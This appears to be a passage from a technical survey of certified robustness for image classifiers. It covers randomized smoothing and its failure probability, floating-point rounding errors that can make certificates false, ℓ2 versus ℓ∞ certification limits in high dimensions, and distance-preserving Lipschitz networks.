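
| Method | Images | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Not broken by PGD (upper limit) | 77.4% | – |
| Certified by low-rank semidefinite relaxation | 76.2% | 47 seconds |
| Certified by α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 300 seconds | 67.2% | 24 seconds |
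| Certified by the best linear relaxation | 20.9% | 8 seconds |

Only 1.2% of the images remained undecided. The gap widens as the radius grows. At radius 1.5, 47.1% of the images stayed correctly classified under PGD, and the low-rank method certified 41.1%. The method even worked on a network with ordinary training, where it certified 91.1% of the images at radius 0.3, while 91.6% stayed correctly classified under PGD.

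These results show that a network can be provably robust without training for certification, and that the near-zero scores of adversarially trained networks may be due to weak verifiers. But the results come from a tiny network that classifies handwritten digits. Nobody has shown similar results for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, for which CTBench's verifier could certify none of ten images after adversarial training.

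### What would settle the dispute

The training bound does not need to be sound at a perturbation radius of 2/255, where networks trained on unsound losses have the highest certified accuracy even after Kaulen and colleagues retuned the alternatives. At 8/255, sound and unsound losses give about the same certified accuracy.

It is still unknown whether tightness would help at 8/255. An experiment could settle this by training the seven-layer network on a tight relaxation with a smoothed loss, giving it the same tuning budget as IBP and MTL-IBP, choosing the settings on held-out images and comparing whole Pareto fronts. If the tight relaxation did better, poor optimisation would explain the paradox. If it did worse even with a smoothed loss, some other property of IBP training would have to explain IBP's success.

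How much a better verifier would help depends on the radius. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network in CTBench has 72.41% accuracy under attack. A verifier that certified slightly more than nine-tenths of the images that the network still classifies correctly would beat every certified-training method in the table, and the network would keep its clean accuracy of 88.67%. On their small MNIST network, Chiu and Zhang certified 98% of the images that PGD could not break. At 8/255, even a perfect verifier could certify at most 35.93% of images on the corresponding CTBench network, which is no better than certified training already achieves. A stronger form of adversarial training raises that limit to 42.48%, and the best model on RobustBench raises it to 75.28%. But to certify that model, a verifier would have to work on far larger networks than any semidefinite method has yet handled.

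## How certain a computed certificate is

A computed certificate can be less certain than the theorem behind it. Smoothing relies on a random sample of noisy copies of the image, so each certificate has a small chance of being false. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where they think guarantees must be absolute. They also object to the thousands of network runs that smoothing needs for each image. Their method limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes, so a single run gives a certified radius that doesn't depend on chance.

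The objection that a smoothing certificate may be false is weaker than it looks, because a little extra computation can make the chance of this extremely small. Deterministic certificates can also be false, because computers round numbers. The objection that smoothing takes too much computation is stronger, and some of the newer ways to speed it up change what it guarantees.

### What α covers

CERTIFY, the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, can return a class and a radius within which the smoothed classifier does not always give that class. For any single input, the probability of this failure is at most α, which is usually set to 0.001. The probability comes only from the random noise, so the bound holds even if an attacker chooses the input, provided that the noise is fresh and unpredictable.

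α applies to one run of the procedure. If someone runs CERTIFY ten times on the same image and keeps the largest radius, the chance of a false certificate can rise to almost 1%. It also applies to one input at a time. With α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 inputs allows up to ten false certificates on average. If every input had the full failure probability, the chance that all 10,000 certificates were true would be about one in 22,000.

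The number of false certificates is probably well below ten. An unlucky sample makes the radius too large, but the certificate is false only if the smoothed classifier changes its prediction within that radius. The radius formula assumes the worst possible base classifier, and most real networks are likely to be robust somewhat beyond the radius it gives.

Cohen and colleagues also show how to correct a whole test result for false certificates. If CERTIFY succeeds on a share S of m test images, the true certified accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − ρ, no lower than

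( S − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ) / (1 − α).

With α and ρ both at 0.001, the published certified accuracy of 43% at radius 0.5 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images becomes at least 42.8%, and the 49% on 500 ImageNet images becomes at least 48.0%. The published results omit this correction because it was so small. Testing only 500 ImageNet images adds a larger uncertainty, with a standard error of about two percentage points, which applies equally to deterministic certificates.

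### Making α smaller

For a unanimous vote over n copies, the lower limit of α^(1/n) depends on α only through the logarithm of α divided by n, so even a large reduction in α has little effect on the radius. The table shows this for 100,000 copies:

| α | False certificates per million inputs, at most, on average | Radius if all copies agree | Radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
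| 0.000001 | 1 | 3.64σ | 2.27σ |
| 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 3.53σ | 2.26σ |

Reducing α from 0.001 to 0.000001 shrinks the largest possible radius by less than 5%. Hu and colleagues say that a lower α requires significantly more noisy copies. For a unanimous vote, however, doubling the copies from 100,000 to 200,000 exactly offsets this reduction in α and leaves the radius unchanged. Cohen and colleagues varied α in their experiments and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it.

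The number of inputs that a system will certify should therefore determine α. If a service certifies a million inputs and wants a 99.9% chance that every certificate is true, α = 0.000000001 is enough. Smoothing can meet a requirement that false certificates be extremely rare, but not that they be impossible, because no sample size brings the chance of error to zero.

### The certified classifier and the deployed vote

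The certificate describes the smoothed classifier, but a deployed system runs PREDICT, which takes a vote over fewer noisy copies of the input than certification uses and abstains when the result is too close. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of unaltered images, while a vote over 10,000 copies took 15 seconds and abstained on 1%.

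PREDICT has its own failure probability. If an attacker changes an image by less than its certified radius, the system returns the certified class or abstains, unless the certificate is false or PREDICT's sampled vote is misleading. With α = 0.001 for both certification and prediction, the chance of either failure is at most 0.002.

Making PREDICT abstain is easier than making it return a wrong class. Suppose the base classifier assigns the correct class to 99% of an image's noisy copies and a single rival class to the rest. If these shares were known exactly, the certified radius would be 2.33σ. The next table shows the lowest vote share that the correct class can have after perturbations of different lengths, and how often PREDICT would then abstain with α = 0.001.

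| Length of the perturbation | Lowest possible vote share | Abstains with 100 copies | Abstains with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | almost never | almost never |
| 1.65σ | 75% | 3% | almost never |
| 2.07σ | 60% | 91% | almost never |
| 2.30σ | 51% | over 99% | 88% |

These are worst cases, and the vote share of a real network may fall more slowly. But the certificate doesn't rule them out, so an attacker may be able to stop the system from answering without leaving the certified ball. Using more copies makes this less likely, except near the edge of the ball.

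The formula for the worst-case vote share also gives the smaller, safer radius that Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying. If the share at the input is p, it stays above q for every perturbation shorter than

σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) ).

For p = 99% and q = 75%, this radius is 1.65σ. Within it, a vote over 100 copies abstains at most about 3% of the time. Someone who deploys the 100-copy vote but quotes the full radius of 2.33σ overstates how reliably the system will answer.

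### What a smoothing certificate costs

In 2019, certifying one image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At those speeds, a single graphics card needs about 42 hours for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 64 days for the 50,000 images normally used to test ImageNet classifiers. Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations of smoothing therefore use no more than 1,000 images. This fairly describes the ImageNet results, but Cohen and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

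Much of the computation goes into certifying large radii. With α = 0.001 and a unanimous vote, certifying a radius of σ takes 40 noisy copies of the input, 2σ takes 301 and 3σ takes 5,114. More copies are needed when the winning class's share of the vote is close to the minimum that the radius requires.

Hu and colleagues need only one network run per image, but each run takes a lot of computation because their ImageNet networks have one to two billion parameters. Some other deterministic methods are slower than smoothing, such as the semidefinite verifier that needed about 25 minutes per image. The objection to smoothing's computation time is therefore valid when the alternative is a network built for fast certification, but not when the alternative is any deterministic method.

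### Better use of the samples

Voráček's improved confidence limit, described earlier, reduces the computation needed by getting more information from each noisy copy. Voráček also uses confidence sequences, which are limits that remain valid however often one checks them during sampling, so sampling can stop early on easy images. CERTIFY has to fix its sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the ordinary limit looks good enough would raise the failure probability above α. Both tools preserve the original guarantee that the failure probability for each input is at most α, whatever the base classifier.

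### Replacing the noisy copies with an approximation

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* runs the network once instead of running it on noisy copies of the input. It treats the last hidden layer as a linear function of the noise, which makes the class scores approximately Gaussian. It then converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of class probabilities. The method samples from this distribution, which takes very little computation, and counts how often the leading class has the highest probability. It applies the Clopper–Pearson limit to that count and uses the usual formula for the radius. The paper reports that certification needs nearly ten times less computation than with ordinary smoothing, and that it is up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

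The confidence limit in this method covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's actual votes, which can be large. Suppose the input is a single number and the last hidden layer stays constant within 0.1 of it, while the network returns a different class everywhere farther away. With σ = 1, the network would assign about 92% of the noisy copies to the other class. But the linear approximation, which uses only the slope at the input, predicts that noise has no effect.

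The paper gives a theoretical argument for its certificates, but this example shows that such an argument has to assume something about the network. Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no such assumption. This difference matters most for networks trained without noise, to which the paper proposes applying its method. Ordinary smoothing with 100,000 copies measures the vote share almost exactly, so if the faster method gave a much larger radius for the same network and noise level, its lower limit on the vote share would probably be too high.

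### Guarantees that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues openly give up the guarantee for each input. They replace the slow certificate with a proxy, a quick test that a prediction passes if, for example, the network's top score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled images from the same source as those the system will receive. In the main version of their method, they run the slow certificate once on these images to find out which of the predictions that pass the proxy are also certified.

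A false approval occurs when an attacker has changed the prediction and the proxy approves it anyway. The simplest calibration rule adds noise to n calibration images and chooses the lowest threshold for which

(1 + number of false approvals) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ),

where r is the attacker's ℓ2 limit. With α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.7%. The smoothing theorem then guarantees that an attacker can raise the average rate of false approvals from 2.7% to at most 5%.

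They report these results on ImageNet at that small radius:

| Method | Share of images certified | Network runs for the certificate | Network runs in total | Guarantee applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 | each input |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 | the average over inputs |
| Proxy first, smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 779 | 829 | the average over inputs |

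The proxy alone still needs 50 runs to choose the class by majority vote, so the total computation falls by a factor of 39. The combination certifies more images than smoothing alone, but the additional 2.29 points are images that passed the proxy's test and that smoothing could not certify.

Here α limits the rate of false approvals averaged over inputs, calibration sets and noise, so the false approvals can be concentrated on particular inputs. If a rare class makes up 5% of the inputs, a 5% limit would allow the proxy to approve a false answer for every image in that class. The average for a single calibration set can also exceed α. The guarantee assumes that the original images, before any attack, come from the same source as the calibration images, so it doesn't cover an attacker who starts from unusual images. Lowering α to 0.001 at the same radius would take more than 2,600 calibration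 images with no false approvals. The method may be suitable for limiting a service's overall error rate, but it can't show that any particular prediction is safe.

### Rounding errors in deterministic certificates

The proofs behind all these certificates treat weights, scores and radii as real numbers. Computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and an exponent. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. The result of a long sum also depends on the order of the additions, so two programs can run the same network and get slightly different scores.

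Rounding can invalidate even the exact radius of a linear classifier. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, tested random linear classifiers and, in about half of the tests, found an input with a different class whose computed distance was within the computed radius. In about 5% of the tests, they could show that the true distance was also within that radius. For linear classifiers trained to separate two MNIST digits, the highest rates were 23.24% by computed distance and 0.16% by true distance.

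Most of these errors are tiny. In one MNIST example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was about 333.6 and the violation appeared only in the thirteenth decimal place. But errors accumulate over many operations and depend on the size of the numbers involved. Jin and colleagues used very large inputs and very small weights to produce errors of up to about 1,000 in the radius.

Complete verifiers have the same problem. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on two small convolutional networks. They darkened test images until the verifier only just certified them, then looked for adversarial examples under five standard programs for computing convolutions. They found false certificates in 82 of 320 combinations of image and program, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10.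 One fast program, which uses the Winograd algorithm, accounted for 32 of these, and another for 8. Whether a certificate is true can therefore depend on which program runs the network.

Jin and colleagues obtained similar results on unaltered MNIST images. For a network with 100 hidden units, they found adversarial examples for 9,671 images, then ran an exact verifier on each image at the distance to its adversarial example. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of them, or 15.83%.

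Both tests were designed to check the edge of the certified region, where even the smallest error matters. A published certified accuracy uses a fixed radius, such as 2/255, so errors of this size affect only images whose true radius is almost exactly that radius. The tests therefore don't imply that 16% of published certificates are false.

Loose bounds give conservative verifiers some protection against rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images in Jia and Rinard's test, but none of the darkened versions. Loose bounds don't guarantee soundness, however. Jia and Rinard also built a network to exploit rounding, and CROWN's certificate for it was false under all five programs. Such false certificates matter when someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

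### Rounding errors in smoothing

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) identified a different weakness in smoothing. The theorem relies on the noisy copies of neighbouring images having heavily overlapping distributions, so that a copy hardly reveals which image it came from. But in floating-point arithmetic, the last digits of a noisy pixel can contain traces of the original value. A base classifier can respond to those traces and behave differently on the noisy copies of two nearly identical images.

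The traces add up over many pixels. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein found another value, at most two brightness steps away, that could have produced less than 99% of the same noisy values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If half of them each have a 99% chance of being consistent with a neighbouring image, the chance that all of that half are consistent is about one in five million. The two images' noise distributions are then almost completely separate, although the theorem treats them as overlapping.

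In their simplest example, smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified a radius of 1.26 although an input at distance 0.82 had a different class. They also built a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes. Its certified accuracy on 1,000 images was 100% at radius 3, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. These tests used the usual failure probability, α = 0.001, but α covers only sampling error, and more noisy copies would not have exposed the fault.

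These classifiers were built to produce false certificates. On ordinary image classifiers, Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between the usual procedure and a sound one. Their main concern is a dishonest company that knows the test images in advance and builds a classifier that appears robust on them. They compare this to the car makers whose vehicles detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them.

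Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothed classifiers and reported success on up to 21.11% of certified MNIST images. That figure is for votes over only 100 noisy copies of each image, and it fell to 4.79% with 10,000 copies at the same noise level. Using more copies reduces sampling error but not rounding error, so most of the successes were probably due to sampling. They also tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and counted a success if any of them changed the vote, which made chance successes more likely. They acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the permitted failure probability.

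### Repairs

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not reliable, because the size of the error depends on the network and the data. Jin and colleagues instead use rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. After every operation, the program rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true value always stays between them. The final lower limit is a valid radius. The method resembles IBP, except that its intervals account for rounding errors instead of an attacker's changes to the input. When they applied rounded interval arithmetic to their random linear classifiers, the attack no longer succeeded on any of them. They left its use in neural network verifiers to later work.

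Verifying a network is harder because the proof also has to cover the program that runs it. Jia and Rinard consider doing all calculations with exact fractions, but expect this to be too slow. The result would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of supports. Directed rounding, which works like Jin and colleagues' method, is more practical. It covers only the implementations that the analysis allows for, so switching to a faster algorithm or a less precise number format can invalidate the guarantee. Jia and Rinard therefore ask the makers of sound verifiers to specify those implementations.

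They also suggest restricting the network to a coarse grid of values. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every hidden value is a multiple of another, each exact sum is a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. As long as the rounding error is less than half that product, the program can recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple. All implementations then agree with each other and with the verifier. However, researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

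For smoothing, Voráček and Hein give a sound procedure that assumes only a source of unbiased random bits. On inputs that take a limited set of values, such as images with 256 brightness levels, it takes essentially no additional time and gives nearly the same certificates as the usual, unsound procedure. Of these repairs, it needs the least computation for image classifiers, and there is little reason to keep using the unsound version.

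### Which claims of certainty are justified

With the floating-point repair, each smoothing certificate is true with probability at least 1 − α, for any base classifier and any input. The user can set α as low as one in a billion with little drawback. A certificate can still be false, and the deployed vote may fail to return an answer for some inputs within the certified radius.

A deterministic method can give certainty about the network as a mathematical function, but certainty about the running system also requires accounting for rounding in both the verifier and the deployed program. Voráček and Hein expect rounding to be manageable for networks like those of Hu and colleagues. They estimate rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ in each layer in single precision, and such networks hardly amplify errors because their scores are designed to change slowly.

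Hu and colleagues have not yet made this correction. They train in bfloat16, which has 16 fewer binary digits than single precision, so rounding errors are about 65,000 times as large. Their radius also depends on the weight matrices being orthogonal, so that multiplying by them leaves distances unchanged. During training, they update these matrices with an approximate formula and restore orthogonality once per pass through the data. A small remaining error would build up over the layers. If each of the 96 matrix multiplications in a 32-block network stretched distances by 0.01%, the certified radius would be about 1% too large.

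One could measure how much each stored matrix stretches distances and reduce the radius accordingly. If the radius also allowed for rounding in the deployed program, the certificates would meet the standard that Hu and colleagues set for critical uses. Without these corrections, their certificates are free of sampling error but do not provide the absolute guarantee that Hu and colleagues say smoothing lacks.

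## Which perturbations can be certified, and how large

Certified training works best against small changes to every pixel (an ℓ∞ ball), while smoothing works best against changes of limited Euclidean length (an ℓ2 ball). Most of this difference comes from the shapes of the two balls.

IBP starts with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, and these limits describe an ℓ∞ ball exactly. They describe an ℓ2 ball poorly, because the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius ε lets every coordinate move by ε at once. For an input with d coordinates, the corners of that box are √d times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. The first hidden layer can avoid this problem, since the exact range of each of its units over an ℓ2 ball is easy to compute. But the problem returns in the next layer, because IBP allows all hidden units to reach their extremes together.

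Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the overlap between the noise distributions around two inputs depends only on the Euclidean distance between them. Cohen and colleagues point out that the vote shares alone can guarantee robustness to perturbations inside an ℓ2 ball, but to none outside it.

Other kinds of noise suit other norms. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, obtained strong results for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. Their noise is uniform between −λ and λ in each coordinate, so the noisy copies of an input fill a cube. Moving the cube by δ uncovers at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ of its volume, and a class's vote share can fall by no more than that. A class with vote share p therefore keeps its majority as long as

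‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(p − ½).

On ImageNet, this noise gave a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 and 25% at 4.0, compared with 40% and 14% for the best earlier method. Training the network to give stable predictions under noise raised certified accuracy to 55% and 39%.

The same noise gives no useful certificate against ℓ∞ attacks. With λ = 1, if an attack shifts all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the two cubes share less than one part in 10²¹ of their volume.

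### Converting between norms

If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d.

In d dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, and only its corners touch the surface. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R is therefore also an ℓ∞ certificate of radius R/√d. The table shows the ℓ2 radius needed for three common ℓ∞ limits.

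| Images | Coordinates | ℓ∞ limit 1/255 | ℓ∞ limit 2/255 | ℓ∞ limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.217 | 0.435 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 150,528 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 12.2 |

The conversion requires a stronger certificate than necessary, because the larger ℓ2 ball also contains attacks that exceed the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 radius of 0.435 lets the attacker change one colour value by 111 brightness steps, although the ℓ∞ limit is 2.

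Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 one also gives a small radius. An ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031.

### SmoothAdv against ℓ∞ attacks

Despite this waste, Salman and colleagues set a record for ℓ∞ robustness by converting their ℓ2 certificates. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SmoothAdv had 68.2% certified accuracy and 86.2% clean accuracy. IBP had 50.0% certified accuracy, and a single network trained by Wong and Kolter's method had 53.9%. An ensemble of these networks reached 63.6%, but its clean accuracy was only 64.1%.

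Extra data explains part of this lead. The 68.2% is the best result among all the networks in the paper, some of which used pre-training or unlabelled images. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) compared methods without extra data. SmoothAdv reached 60.8%, and their own smoothed classifier reached 62.6%. They trained theirs with TRADES, a loss that penalises differences between the predictions on original and attacked images. Both were well ahead of CROWN-IBP, at 54.0%. Certified training has since reached about 65% at this radius.

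Smoothing no longer leads at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Certifying that radius with ℓ2 smoothing requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.75, where none of the SmoothAdv networks exceeds 25% certified accuracy. IBP reaches about 35% at 8/255.

On ImageNet, SmoothAdv beat the previous best ℓ∞ result at 1/255 by 8.2 percentage points. A limit of 8/255 would be far harder to certify because it requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies of the input, CERTIFY cannot give a radius above 3.81σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so σ would have to be at least 3.2. That is more than three times the full range from black to maximum brightness.

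### A limit for every noise distribution

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. For norms above ℓ2, Blum and colleagues proved that every distribution needs more noise as the number of coordinates grows. (The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes, and ℓ∞ is its limit as p grows.)

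Their theorem concerns a noise distribution that keeps the following promise for every base classifier, including randomised ones. Whenever the leading class's vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than δ, no perturbation of ℓp size up to ε changes the decision. If p is at least 2, the noise vector η must then satisfy

E‖η‖₂² ≥ (ε² · d^(2 − 2/p) / 800) · (1 − δ)/δ².

For ℓ∞, the power of d is 2, so after dividing by the d coordinates, the mean square of the noise per coordinate must grow in proportion to d, and its typical size in proportion to √d. For ℓ2, the power is 1, so the noise per coordinate need not grow.

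The proof starts by showing that a permitted perturbation v barely changes the noise distribution. Suppose that the original and shifted distributions give some set S probabilities that differ by more than δ. Then there is a classifier that votes for class 1 more often inside S than outside, with the two rates chosen so that class 1 gets exactly half of the votes after the shift. Class 1 leads by more than δ before the shift but only ties after it, which contradicts the assumption that such a lead survives every permitted perturbation.

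Next, we look at the noise along a single line, divided into intervals of width w. If a shift by w changes the probability of any event by at most δ, the probabilities of any two intervals differ by at most δ. Some intervals far from the centre have almost no probability, so no interval can have more than δ. With δ = 0.1, for example, the noise has to spread over at least ten intervals. Blum and colleagues deduce that the mean square of the noise along the line is at least (w²/200) · (1 − δ)/δ².

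The last step applies this result along many perpendicular lines at once. With four coordinates, one can use

ε(1, 1, 1, 1), ε(1, −1, 1, −1), ε(1, 1, −1, −1) and ε(1, −1, −1, 1).

Each of these perturbations changes every coordinate by only ε but has length 2ε. In general, there are at least d/2 such perturbations, perpendicular to each other and each of length at least ε√(d/2). The noise has to be wide along all of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the mean squares of the noise along these directions add up, which gives the d² in the bound.

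The proof assumes that the certificate uses only the vote shares. The certificate must then hold for every classifier with those shares, including the artificial one built around S. A certificate that used some other fact about the network could exclude that classifier, and then the proof would fail.

The theorem shows how the noise must grow, but its numerical bound is weak. Suppose δ is 0.5, as when two classes split the votes 75 to 25. For ImageNet at 8/255, the theorem then requires a typical noise of at least 0.61 per coordinate, whereas Gaussian noise would need σ = 18 to give the same guarantee. Noise of 0.61 would not by itself rule out a useful classifier, since Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network with σ = 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 57%. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, but they showed that Gaussian noise has nearly the best possible dependence on d.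 Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do with vote shares alone.

They also proved that, for ℓp norms with p > 2, the noise variance must grow with d in at least 99% of the coordinates, so the extra noise cannot be confined to a few pixels.

### Whether larger images tolerate the noise

Yang and colleagues objected that Blum and colleagues had shown that the noise must be large, but not that it would make classification impossible. Their own theorem adds a usefulness condition, which requires that for any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier has noticeably different vote shares on the two. Under this condition, the certified ℓp radius for a fixed vote share is at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/p − 1/2), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. The result holds even if the noise distribution varies from input to input. The proof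 treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions and uses a known limit on how well such a map can preserve distances.

Others found similar limits in the same year. According to Yang and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues proved such a limit for certain classes of noise. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) showed that the radius that smoothing can certify vanishes as p increases.

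*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts the usual argument that larger images tolerate more noise. With Cohen and colleagues' block-averaging construction, doubling an image's width and height doubles the certified ℓ2 radius. It also doubles √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same instead of shrinking.

Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 48×48 and 64×64 pixels, and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar for all three sizes. Blum and colleagues present this as support for their theorem, since the noise had to grow with √d. But accuracy did not fall as the noise grew, which also supports the reply.

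The reply is compatible with the theorem because of its condition on usefulness, which Yang and colleagues call very mild. Two images can be at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 when they differ in only one colour value, and an image classifier does not need to tell such images apart. Noise that grows with √d hides a difference in one pixel, but a difference of 0.1 in every colour value has length 0.1√d, which grows at the same rate as the noise. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle when single coordinates matter, and a much smaller one for photographs whose neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other.

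Even so, certifying an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 remains difficult on ImageNet. Averaging 7×7 blocks turns a 224×224 photograph with noise of σ = 3.2 into a 32×32 thumbnail with noise of σ = 0.46. One way to certify the photograph is therefore to sort such thumbnails into a thousand classes, giving almost every noisy copy of an image the same label. A network that sees the full photograph may do better, but the best SmoothAdv network certified only 25% of CIFAR-10 images at the corresponding radius, with ten classes.

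Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of input dimensions, for instance with an auto-encoder, to get around their result. The attacker still changes the original pixels, so a certificate for the reduced input also needs a limit on how far those changes can move the reduced input.

### Using more than the vote shares

A certificate can avoid the limits set by both theorems if it uses additional facts about the classifier. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) adds the gradient of the vote share, which can also be estimated from noisy copies of the input. The certificate then has to hold only for base classifiers that match both the measured share and gradient.

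The artificial classifier described earlier, which returns class B near 0 and class A everywhere else, shows how this helps. With σ = 1, its ordinary certified radius at the input 0 is only 0.1, although its true radius is infinite. Measuring the gradient there, which is zero by symmetry, rules out the half-space that limits the ordinary radius, because that half-space has a steep gradient. The worst remaining case is an interval around the input on which the base classifier returns A, and the radius rises to 0.44.

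The benefit is much smaller when the vote is already clear. With a share of 99% and a zero gradient, the radius rises only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ. If the gradient is as steep as the share allows, the base classifier must be a half-space. The safe region then extends without limit away from the boundary, but the ℓ2 radius does not improve because the nearest unsafe point is no farther away.

Mohapatra and colleagues report only small gains in ℓ2 radius from gradient information on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They obtained larger gains for ℓ1 attacks and for ℓ2 attacks on a single colour channel, and some improvement for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. They had to design new estimators because estimating the gradient in the obvious way takes far too many samples. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives tight upper limits on how much gradient information can help.

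In principle, using further derivatives could remove the dimension limit completely. Gaussian noise makes the vote share such a smooth function of the input that its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere. All of these derivatives together would be enough to calculate the exact region in which a class keeps its majority, so no impossibility theorem can apply to certificates that use them all. In practice, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* notes that information beyond the second order is hard to use.

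*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* states that its method, which uses a second noise distribution, can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows in proportion to √d. Dividing by √d would then leave a constant ℓ∞ radius. The result depends on assumptions about the base classifier, so it doesn't contradict the theorems, which cover all classifiers.

### Discarding impossible noisy copies

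Gaussian noise pushes many pixels outside the range of a real image, so one might keep only the noisy copies that could be real inputs. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual certificate remains valid if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The box of valid pixel values is convex. But for a given vote share, the formula gives the same ℓ2 radius as before, so this result alone does not remove the factor of √d.

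For other sets, the usual formula can give false certificates, because moving the input also changes how many copies are kept. In one example, the system keeps only copies on which the network's confidence is above 0.9. The formula certifies a radius of 0.19, but the decision changes at a distance of 0.1.

Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this. If nine in ten copies fail the test and the classifier assigns 90% of the rest to one class, that class has 9% of all copies. The general smoothing formula is valid with shares calculated this way and gives the correct radius of 0.1 in the example. For some sets, Khilji and colleagues can certify a larger radius by bounding how widely the remaining copies spread.

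### Networks that cannot stretch distances

One can also design a network whose scores change slowly with the input, as the vote shares of any smoothed classifier do. Suppose the margin over a rival class has Lipschitz constant K, meaning that it changes by at most K per unit of distance. The margin divided by K is then a certified radius, as with the semidefinite certificate, because no shorter perturbation can make the two scores equal. If the full vector of scores has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ2 norm, the difference between two scores has constant √2, because one can rise while the other falls. A margin of 0.5 then certifies a radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

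It is hard to find a small K that is valid for a deep network. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid bound, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4.

Hu and colleagues avoid this looseness in LipNeXt by building the network mainly from operations that preserve distances, such as multiplication by orthogonal matrices. The activation function takes the absolute value of some units and leaves the others unchanged, which cannot increase a distance. Every layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the product of these constants is also at most 1.

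Image networks also need to combine information from neighbouring positions, usually with a convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the image wraps around at the edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and mixes them with the orthogonal matrices.

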